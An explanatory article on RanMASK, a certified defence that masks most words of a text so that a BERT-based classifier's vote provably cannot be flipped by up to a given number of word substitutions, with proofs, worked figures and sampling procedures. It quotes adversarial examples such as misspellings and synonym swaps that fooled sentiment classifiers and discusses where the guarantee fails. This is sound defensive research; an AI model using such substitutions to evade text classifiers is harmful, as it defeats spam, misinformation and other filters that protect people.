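# Random word masking as a certified defence of text classifiers against arbitrary word substitutions

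## What does it mean to certify a classifier against any word substitution?

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or a topic for a news item. Many classifiers build on a pre-trained language model such as BERT, a neural network trained to fill in hidden words in general text, which the user then tunes on labelled examples. These classifiers do well on ordinary text, but someone can often make them return a wrong label by deliberately changing a word or two. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example.

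Random word masking is a defence against such changes. The defender makes many copies of the text, hides a large share of the words in each at random, has a classifier label every copy, and returns the most common label. For some texts, the defender can then prove that an attacker could not change that label by replacing up to a given number of words, whichever words are chosen and whatever replaces them. This proof is called a certificate. The version of the method for text classifiers is called RanMASK.

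### The attack

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, the journal article on RanMASK, print several adversarial examples that fooled a BERT-based sentiment classifier. The classifier labelled "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" as positive. Changing "spend" to "expend" turned the label negative, and so did writing "w0rthwhile" with a zero. "Season grades for every college football team" also went from positive to negative, once when "scores" took the place of "grades" and once when "football" became "fo0tba1l". (It is hard to see what sentiment that sentence had in the first place, which perhaps says something about how such classifiers arrive at their labels.)

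Automated attack programs can find many changes like these. In *SAFER*, a paper on an earlier certified defence, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) ran one against an ordinary BERT classifier of IMDB film reviews. The classifier's accuracy was 91% on unattacked texts (its clean accuracy) and 20.1% under attack by that particular program (its robust accuracy). Film reviews are convenient for testing, but attackers have little to gain from altering them, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *CERT-ED*, a later paper on certified text classification. They also test spam filters and detectors of unreliable news because attackers have more to gain there.

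Training a classifier on adversarial examples helps somewhat. In the IMDB experiments in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), a normally trained model kept 8% accuracy under attack and a model trained on additional altered texts kept 35%. But robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, and a stronger attack may lower it. Levine and Feizi (2019) make the same objection about image defences in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, the paper from which RanMASK takes its method. They argue that surviving existing attacks does not prove a defence is secure in general. Robust accuracy is thus an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attacker, and a certificate gives a lower limit.

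### Budget, distance and radius

A proof of robustness must specify what the attacker may do. Here, the attacker may replace up to d words in a text of h words, each with any other word, where d is the word budget. The attacker may know everything about the classifier and has unlimited time to search.

The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. "I really like the movie" and "I truly like this movie" are at distance 2, since the second and fourth words differ. Write g(x) for the label that the defended classifier gives to a text x. A certificate for x at budget d then establishes that

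g(x′) = g(x) for every text x′ of the same length within Hamming distance d of x.

The distance does not depend on how much a replacement differs from the original word. A synonym, a misspelling, an unrelated word and a string of random characters each count as one substitution, and in this sense the guarantee covers arbitrary substitutions. Replacing "tenderness" with "tendePness" uses one substitution from the attacker's budget, and so would changing more of its letters.

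Earlier certificates for text, from Jia and colleagues and then Ye and colleagues, let the attacker change every word, but only to similar words on a list the defender has in advance. Their guarantees don't hold if the attacker uses a word that is not on the list, and Ye and colleagues leave such "out-of-list" attacks to future work. Zeng and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers will keep to the list, because existing attack programs use tables with up to 50 synonyms per word, generate replacements with BERT, or misspell words. Masking allows any replacement word but limits how many positions the attacker can change, so neither kind of guarantee covers all the attacks the other does.

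The certified radius of a text is the largest budget for which the proof holds. Researchers usually summarise a test set by its median certified radius, which is the largest budget certified, with the correct label, for at least half of the texts. A text that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack counts as minus infinity. If five texts have the results wrong, wrong, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1, whereas leaving out the two misclassified texts would raise it to 2.

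That convention can make a large difference. In one of Levine and Feizi's experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the classifier labelled 61% of the images correctly. The median certified radius was 16 pixels over all images and 33 pixels over the correctly classified ones. A low median can therefore come from weak certificates or from a classifier that is often wrong, and readers need the clean accuracy to tell which.

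### Why nobody can check every case

Trying every permitted alteration of a text could certify it in principle, but there are far too many to try. Zeng and colleagues give an average length of 43 words for AG News, a standard set of news items sorted into four topics. An attacker who may replace five words in an item of that length can choose the positions in 962,598 ways. If each replacement comes from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, every choice of positions allows about 3 × 10^23 combinations of new words, for a total of about 3 × 10^29 texts. A machine that classified a billion texts per second would need nearly ten trillion years to check them. The full count is higher still, because the attacker can also use strings outside any vocabulary of ordinary words, such as "fo0tba1l".

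Longer texts have even more possible versions. Huang and colleagues count the texts inside a certificate to compare defences, and they get about 10^47 for a radius of seven on SatNews, a news-reliability dataset whose articles average 385 words. Going back to lists of similar words would not help much. Jia and colleagues allowed only a handful of alternatives per word but let every word change, and they found that the median IMDB review has 10^31 possible versions.

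So a certificate needs an argument that covers all the alterations together. Such an argument is hard to make for an ordinary neural network, because its output can jump when a single word changes. Random masking avoids this problem by wrapping the network in a procedure that is much easier to reason about.

### Masking and voting

The first of the procedure's three parts is the masking operation, which takes a text and a set of k positions, keeps the words at those positions, and replaces every other word with [MASK]. Applied to "I truly like this movie" with positions 1, 3 and 5, it gives "I [MASK] like [MASK] movie". The result is called a masked copy. RanMASK sets k through the masking rate ρ, the share of words to hide. For a text of h words, k is h − ρh, rounded to a whole number. At a masking rate of 90%, each masked copy of a 43-word news item keeps four words.

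The base classifier f is an ordinary model that labels a single masked copy of a text. Zeng and colleagues train it on texts with words masked at random, so that it learns to classify a text from only some of its words.

The smoothed classifier g puts these together. It picks the k positions uniformly at random, masks the rest, and asks which label f is most likely to return:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(M(x, H)) = c ),

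where M is the masking operation and H is the random set of k positions. The probability that belongs to the winning label is the top-class probability, p. Nobody computes it exactly for texts of any length, because there are too many possible sets H. In practice the defender draws a sample of masked copies and counts votes, which leaves any certificate with a small chance of error that the defender can choose beforehand.

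Zeng and colleagues illustrate the vote with the five-word sentence "I really like the movie", which an attacker has changed to "I truly like this movie". The defender does not know about the change and masks the text it receives. Five random draws, each keeping three words, give the following copies. A base classifier then assigns each copy one of three possible labels.

| Words left visible | Replaced words among them | Label |
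|---|---|---|
| I, like, movie | none | positive |
| I, truly, this | truly, this | negative |
| truly, like, movie | truly | positive |
| I, this, movie | this | neutral |
| truly, like, this | truly, this | positive |

Positive gets three votes, and negative and neutral get one each, so the smoothed classifier returns positive. The estimate of p from this tiny sample is 3/5.

Only the first copy shows neither of the replaced words. It is identical to the copy that the original sentence would have produced from the same three positions, so the attacker cannot affect its label. If most masked copies show no replaced word, the attacker can shift the vote only by a bounded amount, and the certificate relies on that bound. The five-word example illustrates the vote but is far too short to certify anything, because only one of the ten ways to choose three positions avoids both "truly" and "this".

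### Where the method comes from

The idea of hiding most of the input began with images. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) trained and tested image classifiers on pictures with a large random share of the pixels removed. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing them loses less information than one might expect. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their best network classified 83.0% of images correctly with 90% of the pixels removed, compared with 93.9% for a network that used whole images. The networks also resisted the tested attacks better, but there was no proof that they would resist others.

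Levine and Feizi supplied the proof with a method called randomized ablation. Each copy of an image keeps exactly k pixels and replaces the rest with a null symbol distinct from every colour. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they kept 45 pixels per copy and obtained a median certified radius of 8 pixels with 96.7% accuracy. A rival method from the same year, which overwrote pixels with random values, reached a median radius of 4 pixels. The null symbol seems to account for much of the gap, since it lets the network distinguish genuine pixels from replaced ones. In text, the [MASK] symbol marks replaced words in the same way.

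Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) adapted randomized ablation to text in a preprint, and a journal article with the same title appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2023. Because texts vary in length, unlike the images in a dataset, they fixed the share of hidden words rather than the number of visible ones. They also had an advantage over image researchers, because BERT and similar models are pretrained on masked text and already have [MASK] in their vocabulary. *RobustMask* (2025) has since applied the same masking to models that rank search results.

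### What the guarantee leaves out

Hamming distance is defined only between texts of equal length, so the certificate covers only texts with as many words as the original. As Huang and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover an attack that inserts even a single word. Nor does it cover one that deletes a word. The misspelling "fo0tba1l" counts as one substitution, but "foot ball" falls outside the certificate because it replaces one word with two.

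A certified label can also be wrong, because the certificate establishes only that the label stays the same. If the smoothed classifier labels a fraudulent message as legitimate by a wide enough margin, one can certify that mistake as firmly as a correct answer. Counting errors as minus infinity stops them from raising the median certified radius, but this is possible only on a test set, where the true labels are known.

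A further difficulty is that arbitrary substitutions include ones that change the true label. Replacing "worthwhile" with "worthless" in the sentence about the two hours changes only one word but reverses the meaning. If the original sentence has a certified radius of at least one, the smoothed classifier must wrongly label the altered sentence positive too. The preprint defines the attacker by Hamming distance alone. The journal version adds a condition that the change be imperceptible, so that the true label stays the same, but the proof doesn't use this condition and the certificate still covers "worthless". When a single word determines the true label, as often happens with sentiment, a certified radius of even one word guarantees that the classifier will mislabel some other text.

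## Why does hiding most words limit what an attacker can change?

The certificate comes from counting the masked copies that show none of the attacker's replacements. Levine and Feizi worked out this count for pixels, and it applies unchanged to words because it doesn't depend on what the individual pixels or words are.

The worked example from here on is the 43-word news item masked at 90%, so h = 43 and k = 4.

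### Masking both texts at the same positions

Let x be the original text, x′ the attacked text, and S the set of at most d positions where they differ. Let p_c(x) be the probability that the base classifier gives label c to a random masked copy of x. The top-class probability p is p_c(x) for the winning label. The attacker succeeds by making another label the most probable, so we need to bound how much the attack can change each probability.

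To answer it, draw a random set H of k visible positions and mask both texts with it. The draw ignores the words, so H has the same distribution for x as for x′, and using one draw for both texts leaves each probability as it was. There are two cases:

- H avoids S. Every visible word is then the same in both texts, and [MASK] covers everything else. The two masked copies are identical, so the base classifier gives them the same label.
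- H meets S, meaning that it includes at least one position in S. The two copies then differ, and the base classifier may label them in any way at all.

Splitting each probability by case gives

p_c(x) = P(x's copy gets label c and H avoids S) + P(x's copy gets label c and H meets S)

p_c(x′) = P(x′'s copy gets label c and H avoids S) + P(x′'s copy gets label c and H meets S).

The first term on the right is the same in both lines, because the copies are identical whenever H avoids S. Subtracting one line from the other removes it:

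p_c(x′) − p_c(x) = P(x′'s copy gets label c and H meets S) − P(x's copy gets label c and H meets S).

Both remaining terms lie between 0 and P(H meets S), so their difference cannot exceed P(H meets S) in either direction.

The last step is to compute that probability. Write C(h, k) for the number of ways to choose k positions out of h. If the attacker changed exactly d words, C(h − d, k) of those choices avoid all of them. Every choice is equally likely, so H avoids S with probability C(h − d, k)/C(h, k). If the attacker changed fewer than d words, H avoids them more often still. Therefore, for every label c and every attacked text within the budget,

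|p_c(x′) − p_c(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k)/C(h, k).

Δ is the hit probability, the chance that a masked copy shows at least one of d given positions.

The proof assumes nothing about the replacement words, which could even include [MASK], and assumes only that the base classifier always gives the same input the same label. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the classifier's weights. It also holds whichever positions the attacker chooses, since Δ depends only on how many there are. But the proof requires the two texts to have the same length, because inserting a word at the start would shift every later word by one position.

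### How far the vote can move

A 43-word text has C(43, 4) = 123,410 masked copies with four visible words. If an attacker replaces five words, C(38, 4) = 73,815 of these copies contain none of the replaced words, and the other 49,595 contain at least one. Δ is the fraction that contain at least one, 49,595/123,410, or about 0.402. Picking the visible words one at a time gives the same result. The probability that all four picks miss the replaced words is 38/43 × 37/42 × 36/41 × 35/40, or about 0.598, and Δ is 1 minus this probability.

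This calculation also shows why the defender has to hide most of the words. For a single replaced word, Δ is k/h, the share of words left visible, which is 0.093 when four words are visible. If the defender hid only about half of the text, leaving 21 words visible, Δ would be 0.488 for one replaced word and 0.744 for two. An attacker who can replace two words could then influence about three quarters of the vote.

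### From a bounded shift to a certificate

Suppose the winning label has probability p on the original text. After the attack its probability is at least p − Δ. If

p − Δ > 1/2,

the label still wins more than half of all masked copies, so no other label can have more. This is the simpler of the two certificates that Levine and Feizi give. For the 43-word text it works out as follows.

| Word budget d | Copies showing no replaced word | Δ | p must exceed |
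|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111,930 | 0.093 | 0.593 |
| 2 | 101,270 | 0.179 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 91,390 | 0.259 | 0.759 |
| 4 | 82,251 | 0.334 | 0.834 |
| 5 | 73,815 | 0.402 | 0.902 |
| 6 | 66,045 | 0.465 | 0.965 |
| 7 | 58,905 | 0.523 | impossible |

To certify a prediction against changes to any five words, the base classifier must give the winning label to more than 90.2% of the masked copies, each showing only four words. For seven words, even a unanimous vote isn't enough, because only 58,905 copies would hide all the changed words and a majority requires 61,706.

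In practice, the defender estimates p from a sample of masked copies and uses a cautious lower estimate in the inequality. Zeng and colleagues computed RanMASK's published radii from a modified form of this inequality, so those radii need a separate check.

### Using the runner-up

Requiring more than half of the copies can be stricter than necessary. With four topics, a label can win with well under half of the vote if the other three share the rest. Levine and Feizi's other certificate therefore uses the runner-up, the label with the second-highest probability, q. After the attack the winner has at least p − Δ and any other label has at most q + Δ. The winner stays ahead if

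p − q > 2Δ.

The factor of two appears because a copy that switches from the winner to the runner-up both lowers the winner's total and raises the runner-up's.

With two labels, as in sentiment analysis, q is 1 − p and the two conditions are the same. With three or more labels, q is at most 1 − p, so any text that meets the first condition also meets the runner-up condition, and some texts meet only the runner-up condition. For example, a news item with p = 0.86 and probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04 for the other topics fails the first condition for five replaced words, since 0.86 is below 0.902. But it meets the runner-up condition, because the gap between winner and runner-up is 0.81, just above 2Δ = 0.804. The runner-up condition can also certify a text with p below one half. If p = 0.45 and q = 0.19, the gap is 0.26, which is enough to certify the text against one replaced word.

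So if the defender knew the exact probabilities, they would always compare p with the runner-up's probability. With estimated probabilities, the choice is less clear, because this comparison needs a lower limit on p and upper limits on the other labels' probabilities, all of which must hold at once. Levine and Feizi warn that this can add a lot of estimation error when there are many labels. The p − Δ > 1/2 form needs only the lower limit on p, and they used it in their experiments.

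That worry seems to matter little when the sample is large. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, tested both forms on 500 images from each of two datasets, with 100,000 ablated copies per image. (This is a different Jia from the author of the certificate for lists of similar words.) For an attacker who changes five pixels, the runner-up form certified the correct label for 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images, and the simpler form did so for 61.0%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the figures were 60.8% and 58.6%. These gains of 13 and 11 images are modest, but the runner-up form was also ahead for every smaller number of changed pixels they tested. With only a few hundred copies and many labels, the simpler form might well certify more images.

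### The ceiling on the radius

Certifying seven substitutions was impossible in the example with any base classifier, and the runner-up form doesn't change that. The gap p − q can never exceed 1, so both conditions fail once Δ reaches one half. The masking alone therefore sets a maximum certified radius, whichever classifier is used.

This ceiling is easier to see if the defender masks each word independently with probability ρ, as Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, do for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network from their own features and those of their neighbours. The defender in effect tosses a biased coin for every word, so the number of visible words varies from copy to copy. All d replaced words are hidden with probability ρ^d, which gives

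Δ = 1 − ρ^d.

The rest of the proof is unchanged. Since Δ must stay below one half, certifying d words requires ρ^d > 0.5, or equivalently

ρ > 0.5^(1/d).

Certifying a text against even one substituted word requires a masking rate ρ above 50%, even if the base classifier labels every masked copy correctly. Scholten and colleagues state this limit for ablation certificates of this kind.

The next table lists the largest budget each rate allows. The last two columns are for a 43-word text when the defender keeps a fixed number of words, rounded as in RanMASK.

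| Masking rate ρ | Ceiling, independent masking | Words kept out of 43 | Ceiling, fixed number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 word | 13 | 1 word |
| 80% | 3 words | 9 | 2 words |
| 90% | 6 words | 4 | 6 words |
| 95% | 13 words | 2 | 12 words |

At a given masking rate, the ceiling on changed words doesn't depend on the length of the text if each word is masked independently, and hardly depends on it if a fixed number of words stays visible. At a rate of 90%, the ceiling is six words for both a 43-word news item and a 385-word article. Six words are 14% of the news item but under 2% of the article, so at the same rate the guarantee covers changes to a much smaller share of a long text.

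To protect the same share, the defender would have to keep the number of visible words roughly constant instead. Showing four words out of 385 would raise the ceiling to about 60 replaced words, provided that a classifier can make useful predictions from so few. Even in the extreme case of a single visible word, where Δ = d/h, the certified radius is always less than half the length of the text.

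### Fixed number or independent masking?

Masking each word independently gives a slightly smaller Δ than keeping exactly k words, at the same average number of visible words. Scholten and colleagues prove this for every budget above one. When exactly four words stay visible, hiding one replaced word makes the others a little more likely to be visible. In the 43-word example, the probability that all d replaced words are hidden is 39/43 × 38/42 × 37/41 and so on, for d factors. Independent masking at the same average rate replaces every factor with 39/43, the largest of them. For five words Δ falls from 0.402 to 0.386, and for seven it falls from 0.523 to 0.495. Because 0.495 is just below one half, seven words then look certifiable for texts with p above 0.995.

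Most texts, though, cannot reach that value of p. When each word is masked independently, about 1.5% of the copies of a 43-word text show no words. These blank copies are the same for every 43-word text, so the base classifier always gives them the same label. If a text has a different label, its p cannot be above 0.985. The defence can therefore certify the seventh word only if the text has the same label as the blank copy.

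The effect is much stronger in short texts. Scholten and colleagues compare the two schemes for ten items with one visible on average, and find that at most six changes can be certified with independent masking and four with a fixed number. However, if a ten-word text were masked independently at this rate, 35% of the copies would be blank. Any label other than the one given to blank copies could then have a p of at most 0.651, which is enough to certify only one changed word, whereas keeping exactly one word per copy still allows four. (In their graphs, a fully masked copy still contains the links between nodes, so the problem may be smaller there.) A smaller Δ is therefore not always an advantage, because the masking that reduces it can also lower the maximum p.

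*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the group behind CERT-ED, deletes words independently of one another instead of masking them. For substitutions, it obtains the same radius as independent masking at the same rate, which is slightly tighter than the bound for keeping exactly k words. This radius also covers insertions and deletions.

### Could a better proof certify more words?

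The proof assumes that the attacker can choose the base classifier's output on every copy that shows a replaced word. Any proof must assume this unless it uses some fact about the base classifier.

No bound smaller than Δ on the change in the probability of the correct label can hold for every base classifier. Suppose a base classifier returns the correct label exactly when a masked copy contains at least one of the original words at the attacked positions. On the original text, this happens with probability Δ. The attack replaces all of those words, so the classifier is never right afterwards, and the probability of the correct label falls by exactly Δ.

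A variant of this classifier shows that the certificate can't be improved either. Suppose p is 0.90 in the 43-word example, slightly too low to certify five words. The base classifier then labels 111,069 copies correctly. Suppose these are all 49,595 copies that show at least one of the five words the attacker will replace, plus 61,474 others, and that the remaining 12,341 copies all get the same wrong label. The attacker now replaces the five words, and the base classifier gives that wrong label to every copy that shows a replacement. The correct label keeps 61,474 copies and the wrong one has 61,936, so the wrong label wins. A defender who knows only that p is 0.90 can't rule out this classifier, and so can't certify five words.

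Jia, Wang and colleagues prove the general result that, under mild conditions and for any budget larger than the certified radius, some base classifier has label probabilities consistent with everything the defender knows and yet loses the correct label or ends in a tie. They also found a small improvement that Levine and Feizi had missed. Each label's probability must be a whole number of copies divided by C(h, k), so the defender can round the lower limit on p up to the next such value and round the upper limit on q down. This tightens each limit by less than 0.00001 in the 43-word example, and it made a negligible difference on their image datasets. Their main result extends the certificate to lists, proving that a label stays among a given number of most likely labels. For lists longer than one label, their radius is within one pixel of the best possible.

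The bound, however, covers the worst case, where the attacker controls the label of every copy that shows a replaced word. In the example, 42,180 of these 49,595 copies show only one replaced word alongside three unchanged ones, and an ordinary classifier would presumably label many of them correctly. The true radius of a real smoothed classifier may therefore be well above the certified one.

Experiments on images give some direct evidence of this. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) used a different kind of randomness, but their certificate is also the best possible without assumptions about the base classifier. They tested it on a black-and-white version of MNIST by trying every possible change of one or two pixels. For one pixel, the certificate covered 92.1% of the images, and the exhaustive search showed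 that 95.4% were safe. For two pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%, so about 15% of the images were safe but not certified. The gap is larger in Levine and Feizi's MNIST results, where an actual attack needed to change a median of 31 pixels, against the certified 8. Some of that gap may be due to a weak attack, since 31 is only an upper limit on the true figure.

Assumptions about the base classifier can close the gap. Lee and colleagues computed the exact worst case for decision trees that use each feature at most once. The sources discussed here give no comparable result for a network like BERT. A certificate that works for any base classifier also lets the defender swap in a better model without redoing the proof.

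### Why a visible gap beats a random word

A defender could also hide words by replacing them with random ones. "I truly like this movie" might become "I gravel like seven movie", with nothing to show which words were replaced.

Lee and colleagues used this kind of randomness. They kept each pixel value with a fixed probability and otherwise changed it to a random different value. On MNIST, their method reached only half the median radius of Levine and Feizi's ablation method. On ImageNet, its median radius was 1, compared with 16 for ablation.

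The comparison isn't perfectly even. Lee and colleagues' MNIST images were purely black and white, and their ImageNet radius counts each of a pixel's three colour channels separately, so a radius of 1 covers only one channel of one pixel. Sampling doesn't explain the gap, because Levine and Feizi got the same medians when they repeated their certification with Lee and colleagues' sample sizes and confidence level. Jia, Wang and colleagues later compared the methods in whole pixels. Against a change to one pixel, they certified 60.2% of ImageNet images with Levine and Feizi's method and 33.8% with Lee and colleagues'. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 70.4% and 18.8%.

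Leaving a visible gap helps almost entirely because the base classifier can tell which values are genuine, which makes it much easier to reach the p needed for a certificate. The required p is nearly the same with either method, at least for a single change. If the defender keeps 10% of the values, certifying one change requires p above 0.596 with random replacement and above 0.600 with ablation.

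Levine and Feizi compared how many bits of information about an image ablation and random replacement preserve. They took images of ImageNet size, with 150,528 colour values of 8 bits each, and set both methods to certify one change at p = 0.596. Ablation can then keep 14,521 values, each with its full 8 bits, for a total of 116,168 bits. Random replacement keeps slightly more values on average, about 15,053, but a copy carries only around 50,590 bits about the original image because any given value might be genuine or noise. The calculation treats all colour values as equally likely and independent, which Levine and Feizi acknowledge is untrue of real images, so the roughly twofold difference is only an illustration.

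The same formula gives masking a proportionally smaller advantage for text than for images. With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely words and 10% of the words kept, masking conveys about 1.56 bits per position and random replacement about 1.09. The advantage is smaller because a genuine word carries more information than a genuine colour value, while uncertainty about which positions are genuine removes the same 0.47 bits per position in both cases. Real words are far from equally likely, and context often reveals which ones are random, so the large gap on ImageNet may not hold for text.

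The choice of symbol seems to matter less than whether the classifier can recognise the gaps. When Levine and Feizi replaced their null symbol with the average pixel value of the training images, the median radius fell only from 8 to 7 on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10. Few MNIST pixels have that average shade of grey, so the network could still identify the missing ones. The certificate's proof works with any fixed filler, but [MASK] is a natural choice for text because it doesn't occur in ordinary writing.

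Random replacement has one theoretical advantage, which is that it avoids masking's ceiling. A masked copy that shows "fo0tba1l" can only have come from the attacked text, so a worst-case base classifier can treat all such copies differently. With random replacement, "fo0tba1l" might also appear by chance in a copy of the original, provided the defender draws from a vocabulary that contains it. The required p then stays below 1 for every budget smaller than the whole input, but it gets close to 1 quickly when the defender keeps a large share of the values. The certificate is also much harder to compute than masking's, where Δ takes one line of arithmetic. At ImageNet size, Lee and colleagues needed about four days for each combination of noise level and radius, although they could reuse the result for every image and model.

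## How is a certificate computed from a limited number of masked copies?

To certify a prediction, the defender compares p with 1/2 + Δ. The defender can calculate Δ exactly from its formula but has to estimate p from a sample of masked copies, because a 385-word article masked at 90% has more than 10^50 possible copies.

### The procedure

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the procedure for images with random noise added to every pixel. Levine and Feizi then applied it to ablation. For masked text, it works as follows.

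1. Split the text into h words and compute k from h.
2. Draw a first batch of masked copies, label each one with the base classifier, and note the most common label, c.
3. Draw a fresh second batch of n copies and count how many of them get label c. Call this count v.
4. From v and n, compute a lower limit on the probability of c that holds with confidence 1 − α, where α is the accepted risk of error.
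5. Starting from d = 0, compute Δ and check whether the lower limit minus Δ exceeds 1/2. Raise d by one each time the check passes, stop at the first failure, and return c with the last d that passed. If even d = 0 fails, abstain.

The search can stop at the first failure because Δ only grows as d increases, so every larger budget would fail too. Statistical error enters only at step 4, and every budget uses the same lower limit, so checking many budgets does not increase the risk of error.

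The usual choice for step 4 is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the value of p at which a count of v or more would have probability exactly α. Any smaller p would make the observed count even more surprising, so the defender rules it out. As Zeng and colleagues write it,

lower limit = the α-quantile of the Beta(v, n − v + 1) distribution,

which standard statistical software computes directly. The limit is 0 if no copy gets the label, and α^(1/n) if all of them do. Unlike the familiar "estimate plus or minus a margin", which relies on a bell-curve approximation, this bound is valid for every sample size and every p.

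Suppose 5,000 copies of the 43-word news item each show four words, and the classifier labels 4,750 of them "sports". The observed share is 0.950, and the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 0.945. Subtracting Δ leaves 0.852 for one replaced word, 0.765 for two, 0.685 for three, 0.611 for four and 0.543 for five. For six words the result is 0.480, which is below one half, so the procedure returns "sports" with a certified radius of five.

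### Why the label needs its own batch

A label can win a batch partly by chance, so its count in that batch tends to overstate its probability. Using the same batch to choose the label and to bound its probability would save computation, but it would make false certificates more likely. Suppose the base classifier is evenly split between two labels, so that a certificate of any size would be wrong for either. Each label has a chance of up to 5% of a count high enough to push its lower limit above one half. If the same votes are used for both steps, either label can be wrongly certified, and the risk nearly doubles to 10%. If a separate first batch fixes the label in advance, only that label can cause an error, and the risk stays at or below 5%.

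The danger is slight for larger budgets. Certifying one word in the example requires p above 0.593, and two labels can't both be near that value. Still, separate batches make the stated confidence hold in every case, and the first batch can be small. If the first batch gives the wrong label, that label will probably get less than half of the second batch, and the procedure will abstain. A bad first batch usually leaves the defender without a certificate, but does not raise the chance of a false one above α.

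*Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies the same two-batch procedure and bound to certify the image fingerprints that platforms use to recognise known pictures.

### What the confidence level covers

Cohen and colleagues prove that the procedure returns a false certificate with probability at most α. This probability is over the random draw of masked copies, not over attacks, so a certificate at 95% confidence does not mean that one attack in twenty succeeds. If the lower limit is below p, no attack within the budget changes the smoothed label, however many the attacker tries. If an unlucky draw puts the limit above p, the radius may be too large, and a successful attack may exist.

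Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that the confidence level describes the procedure over many uses, not any single result. Over 1,000 test texts at 95% confidence, one should expect up to 50 lower limits to be too high. Far fewer radii will be wrong, because a slightly high limit matters only if it crosses the threshold for another word. The 5% risk is therefore mostly a concern for texts that only just pass. In the worked example, the five-word certificate is false only if p is 0.902 or less. At 0.902, the expected count is about 4,510, and the observed 4,750 would be more than 11 standard deviations above it.

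Raising the confidence level to 99.9% therefore reduces the lower limit only from 0.945 to 0.940, and the certificate still covers five substituted words. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that their certified accuracy on ImageNet hardly depended on the confidence level.

A defender can't draw another batch whenever a text fails and keep the first certificate that succeeds, because, as Voráček notes, a single test already uses up the whole error allowance. For a text sitting exactly at a threshold, ten independent attempts at 95% confidence could give a false certificate with probability of up to 40%.

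### The deployed label is a sample too

The theorem applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which takes the vote over all masked copies. A deployed system only estimates that vote from a sample, so its label for an attacked text can be wrong even if the certificate is right. Levine and Feizi state this distinction and give prediction a separate sampling step with its own error rate.

Their prediction step, also taken from Cohen and colleagues, abstains when the vote is too close. It tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between the two leading labels, and returns no label if the test can't rule that out at level α. This limits the probability of returning a label other than the ideal one to at most α. With 1,000 copies divided between two labels and α = 0.05, the leader needs at least 532 votes. Five copies would never be enough at this level, because a fair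 coin produces a unanimous vote of five 6.25% of the time. RanMASK's prediction procedure has no such test and always returns the leading label.

Abstentions are rare on ordinary inputs if the sample is large. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier abstained on 0.45% of images when 45 pixels were visible and on 5.65% when only five were, presumably because votes are closer with fewer visible pixels.

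An attacker can make them much more common. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attack just inside the certified radius may leave the correct label with barely more than half of the vote. In the worked example, a five-word attack could reduce its share to 0.543. If a single rival took the rest, a 1,000-copy prediction would abstain about a quarter of the time. A plain majority of 1,000 copies would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time, but with 100 copies, the number Zeng and colleagues used when they ran attacks, it would be wrong about one time in five. (Levine and Feizi counted a forced abstention as a successful attack in their own tests.)

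Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a margin above one half instead. Requiring the lower limit minus Δ to exceed 0.55 would reduce the radius in the example from five words to four. If an attacker can change at most four words, the correct label keeps at least 0.611 of the vote, and a sample of 1,000 copies would almost always show that lead.

The deployed estimate also depends on the attacker not knowing which masks the defender will draw. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states that, for smoothing in general, the attacker may know the model but the defender must draw new randomness for every query. If a defender reused the same 100 masks for every 43-word text, each position would be visible in about nine copies on average, but some would be visible in 15 or so. An attacker who replaced the five words visible in the most copies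 could influence roughly half of the copies, compared with the 40% that Δ allows for.

In use, the defender has only the text they receive, which someone may already have altered. A certificate for that text can still cover the original, because Hamming distance is symmetric. If the received text has a certified radius of five and the attacker replaced at most five words, then the unknown original is also within that radius, and the ideal smoothed classifier gives both texts the same label.

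### How many copies are enough?

The next table compares published sample sizes. The last column shows the lower limit each would give if 95% of the second batch agreed.

| Procedure | First batch | Second batch | Confidence | Model calls per input | Lower limit at 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, CERT-ED | 1,000 | 4,000 | 95% | 5,000 | 0.944 |
| Zeng and colleagues, RanMASK | 1,000 | 5,000 | 95% | 6,000 | 0.945 |
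| Levine and Feizi | 1,000 | 10,000 | 95% | 11,000 | 0.946 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 100 | 100,000 | 99.9% | 100,100 | 0.948 |

All four would certify five words in the running example, although the last uses twenty times as many model calls as the first. A second batch of only 100 copies would give a lower limit of 0.898 and certify four words. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so each further gain requires more additional copies than the last.

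Large samples help mainly when p is just above the threshold for a given radius. With 5,000 copies, certifying a radius of five words requires about 4,545 votes for the label, or 90.9%, whereas just over 90.2% would be enough if p were known exactly. Texts between these two figures lose one word of radius to sampling error. Such texts are probably uncommon, since larger samples did not change Levine and Feizi's median radii.

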